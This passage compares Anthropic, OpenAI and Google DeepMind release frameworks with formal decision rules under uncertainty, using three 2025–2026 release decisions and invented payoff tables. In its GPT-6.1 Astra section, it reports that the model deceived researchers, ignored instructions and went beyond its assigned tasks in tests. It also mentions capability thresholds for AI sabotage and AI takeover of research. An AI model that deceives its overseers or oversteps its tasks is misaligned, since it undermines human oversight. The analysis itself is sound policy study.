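Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for deciding what safeguards a new model needs before release. The companies wrote these voluntarily, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the frameworks have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. None of the companies publishes a credal set or names a decision rule, but the frameworks set out what leads to a restriction and what lifts it, so they can still be compared with the three rules.

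### What triggers a restriction and what lifts it

All three frameworks start from what a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. The first two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use such weapons. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the few leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. The third covers AI systems that could commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, and the fourth covers systems that could take over AI research or dramatically speed it up.

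OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves AI. In each area, a model can reach a "High" level, where it significantly increases an existing danger, or a "Critical" level, where it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI tracks an area only if tests can measure how close a model is to enabling the harm, and if the harm is plausible, severe, new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

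The plausibility condition resembles Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic. The measurement condition is harder to defend under ambiguity. A danger that nobody knows how to test for goes on a list for further research and leads to fewer restrictions, even though it may be the one people understand least.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses capability levels to identify models that could pose severe risks.

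Once a model crosses a threshold, the company needs a case for releasing it. Anthropic recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" that the model will not make users significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects to meet this standard for the lower weapons threshold but doesn't promise to meet it alone in every case. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the company's leaders make the final decision. At Google DeepMind, according to a summary by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, an internal body must approve a *safety case* before a model's broad release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

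These standards can be read as a version of Häggström's burden of proof, under which a company may release a system only if every p in the credal set is at or below some acceptable limit, L. This test differs from all three rules because it ignores the size of the benefits. If L is 5%, full release fails in the release example because one team's estimate is 20%. It would still fail if a harmless release were worth 1,000 instead of 10, even though full release would then be the best option on every probability in the set. The test can also be too lenient. If p were known to be 4% and a harmless release were worth only 1, the system would pass even though releasing it would have an expected value of about −2.6.

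None of these standards gives a number for L, so much depends on what a company means by "strong" or "sufficiently". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that in established risk management, organisations decide how much risk they will accept during planning, before they analyse the risks. If a company decides what counts as a strong argument only after seeing its test results, it can choose a standard that its model already meets.

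### Benefits and the conduct of rivals

Whether a framework takes account of benefits depends partly on how it defines risk. Ziosi and colleagues compare two international standards. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which covers opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it as the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the Guide 51 definition because protecting human life is the main aim in safety-critical settings such as frontier AI. That definition helps people decide which dangers to reduce, but not whether a release does more good than harm.

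Anthropic comes closest to asking about the net effect. One aim of its policy is to ensure that the benefits of its models exceed their harms for the world at large. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it must explain whether the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. The policy doesn't specify how to weigh them, so Anthropic could use a best guess, Gamma-maximin or an informal judgment. OpenAI's test of its safeguards doesn't include this comparison. Benefits affect the test only indirectly, because the advisory group tries to keep its recommendations as targeted and "non-disruptive" as it can.

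Both companies also take their rivals' actions into account. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Under the framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

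Being safer than a rival's system would not be enough on its own to justify a release, because a second system can add a second chance of disaster. The condition about overall risk would rule out a release that added this risk, if OpenAI applied the condition to the whole release and not only to the change in safeguards.

Rivals can also make Anthropic's requirements stricter. Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' protections, and to delay until it does, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the Risk Report if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' systems already pose.

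### Claude Opus 4: stricter safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic did not know whether its new model, Claude Opus 4, could significantly help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic could hold the model back, release it with ordinary safeguards, or release it with a stricter set called ASL-3, and it chose the last option. Its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, said that Anthropic had not established that the model needed the stricter safeguards but could no longer rule it out.

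Anthropic's rules at the time favoured this choice. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Since October 2024, it had also required an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold, partly because tests chosen in advance could miss new dangers. If the company was uncertain about a model, it therefore had reason not to rely on the ordinary safeguards.

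The advice the three rules would have given depends on how much the stricter safeguards reduce the model's value, for example by making it refuse harmless questions. In this invented example, the chance p that the model could give dangerous help is between 0.02 and 0.20. Release with ordinary safeguards is worth +5 if the model could not give such help and −15 if it could, so its expected value is 5 − 20p. The stricter safeguards prevent nine tenths of the 20-point loss.

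| Cost of stricter safeguards | Expected value with them | They are better than ordinary safeguards if p is above | Safeguards that maximality permits | Safeguards that Gamma-maximin selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.8 − 2p | 1.1% | Stricter | Stricter |
| 1 | 4 − 2p | 5.6% | Either | Stricter |
| 4 | 1 − 2p | 22.2% | Ordinary | Ordinary |

Releasing with ordinary safeguards is better than holding back at every probability in the range, since holding back is worth zero and releasing is worth more. A developer with a best guess of the probability would compare that guess with the figure in the third column.

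The filters in ASL-3 covered a narrow range of subjects, so the first row is probably the closest to Anthropic's situation. All three rules favour the stricter safeguards in that row, so the decision is not evidence that Anthropic follows a worst-case rule. The "cannot rule out" standard depends on the upper end of the probability range, as Gamma-maximin does in this example, but it doesn't include the cost. If a 20% chance of dangerous help was too high, the standard would require the stricter safeguards even in the last row, where they are worse than the ordinary ones at every probability.

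*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI acted on a similar possibility in August 2026. Preliminary evidence suggested that its upcoming model, Astra, "may" have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Before confirming this, OpenAI applied its strictest security requirements and temporarily slowed its work. These precautions included a two-week pause in part of its training, so they were probably more burdensome than a filter on a few subjects.

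### Claude Mythos Preview: access for selected organisations

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to another new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a large increase in its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations to help them secure their software. It could instead have released the model to everyone or kept it from all outside users.

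Outsiders could not easily tell how dangerous a general release would have been. That June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

This decision resembles the limited release in the release example. Let p be the chance that general access would lead to serious attacks. The limited release in that example becomes less valuable as p rises, but access for defenders may become more valuable, because they have more to gain from fixing their software before attackers get a similar model. The figures for general release come from that example, and the others are invented.

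| Option | Expected value | At p = 0.02 | At p = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 10 − 100p | +8 | −10 |
| Selected organisations only | 3 + 10p | +3.2 | +5.0 |
| No outside access | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gamma-maximin favours giving access only to selected organisations, and so does any best guess above about 6.4%. Maximality permits both general release and selected access but rules out keeping the model from everyone. This exclusion is more robust than in the release example, where a single estimate of 27% was enough to make holding back permissible again, because here selected access is better than no outside access at every p from 0 to 1. But the formula assumes that the selected organisations neither misuse the model nor let anyone steal it. If they might, selected access might do more harm than good when p is high.

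In June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as the restricted one, for general use. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the model had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. If Anthropic already expected in April to be able to do this, it was choosing between an immediate general release and a safer one about two months later. The public would then have lost only two months of benefits by waiting, which makes the case for an immediate general release considerably weaker than the table suggests.

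### GPT-6.1 Astra: no release

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests, the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

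These faults are not among the dangerous capabilities that OpenAI's framework tracks. But the framework calls for safeguards against misaligned models as well as malicious users, and it suggests very few signs of deception as one argument that a model is safe. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had already judged Astra to be its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. In August it had also begun to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour and said that it needed an approach beyond the existing framework. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra fits these requirements, though it is an inference that they determined the decision.

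OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, so customers already had a very capable model. Releasing GPT-6.1 would have added only its improvement over Astra, though according to Gangwar that improvement was expected to be major, especially at tasks without human help.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that releasing the model was worth +2 if its faults did little harm and −30 if they did serious harm. The expected value of release would then be 2 − 32p, which runs from about +1.4 at p = 0.02 to −4.4 at p = 0.20. If OpenAI's only options were to release this version or abandon it for good, maximality would permit both. Gamma-maximin would favour abandoning it, and using a best guess of p would favour release only if that guess was below 0.0625.

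OpenAI could also fix the problems and release a successor. If the delay reduced the benefit by 0.2 and the repairs removed nine tenths of the danger, this plan would be worth 1.8 − 3.2p. It is better than immediate release whenever p is above about 0.7%, so all three rules would reject immediate release. The assumption of a short delay looks reasonable in hindsight, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But in September the company could not be certain whether the repairs would work or how long they would take. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. Much longer delays would weaken the case for waiting.

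OpenAI also had different evidence, because its tests had found actual faults, while Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 had failed to rule out a danger. A developer who always relied on a best guess of the risk would raise that guess after finding faults, and could shelve the model without giving special weight to the worst case.

### Other explanations for the same choices

Each company chose an option that Gamma-maximin favours on the invented figures, but this doesn't show that any of them follows that rule, because a high enough best guess would have led to the same choices. A decision could reveal a company's rule only where the rules disagree, as in the second row of the Opus 4 table. Even then, outsiders would need to know what range of probabilities the company considered reasonable and how it valued the outcomes.

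Commercial motives could also explain much of what the companies did. Filters that block a few dangerous subjects cost little and reassure business customers. Giving a model to selected organisations first suits a company that is short of computing power or wants to win large customers. Few businesses would pay for an AI agent that deceives them or uses their software without permission. The evidence here does not show that these motives determined the decisions, but each would have encouraged the same choices as concern for the public.

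Companies can also change a standard shortly before they have to meet it. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic put into effect a version of its policy that removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security requirements. Anthropic explained that the main weapons danger came from large numbers of users getting past the model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal the model. That is a reasonable argument about where the risk lies, but outsiders would have more reason to trust the standard if someone without a stake in the release had approved the change.

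A cautious decision with a commercial motive can still be right, but it is a poor guide to what the company would do when caution was expensive. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, but the company dropped that unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The three release decisions were much easier than such a pause, since each left the company involved with a model it could sell or a way to release something similar soon afterwards.

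### Do the people who decide understand the case?

A strong argument for safety offers little protection if the people who approve a release do not understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) think that a well-written safety case no longer shows that those people understand the argument, because teams are under pressure to release quickly and AI systems can write coherent-looking documents that nobody has thought through.

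They propose that the decision-maker make a personal statement. It covers the decision, how the decision-maker has framed it, the system in its setting and the argument that the system is safe. The decision-maker has to show that they can explain, reason about, make predictions from, challenge and revise each of these. They also have to list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

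Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two cases. The first was a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. The second, with far greater uncertainty and higher stakes, was the argument in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superhuman AI with anything like present methods would kill everyone. When uncertainty is low, the evidence can include direct measurements of the system. In a case like the second, it may consist mostly of theoretical arguments, but Barrett and colleagues still require those arguments to be connected to known facts. High stakes also call for much more detailed justification, perhaps more than any one person can grasp.

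In both cases the argument relies on simplifications, and the decision-maker has to show that they are true enough for the decision. A board using the release example would have to defend the assumption that a system is either harmless or harmful, with nothing in between. It would also have to explain why 20% belongs in the credal set and 30% does not, which could reveal that somebody chose the range for convenience.

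But the method doesn't replace a decision rule. Two board members could understand the same evidence equally well, accept the same range, and still disagree about whether the 20% estimate should prevent a full release. Barrett and colleagues suggest that it may be useful to learn that we can't understand a highly advanced AI. Someone who follows Gamma-maximin could take that inability as a reason to hold back, while someone who uses a best guess would still have to decide how far it should raise p. Barrett and colleagues have not yet given their tests of personal understanding to anyone, so the tests are also unproven.
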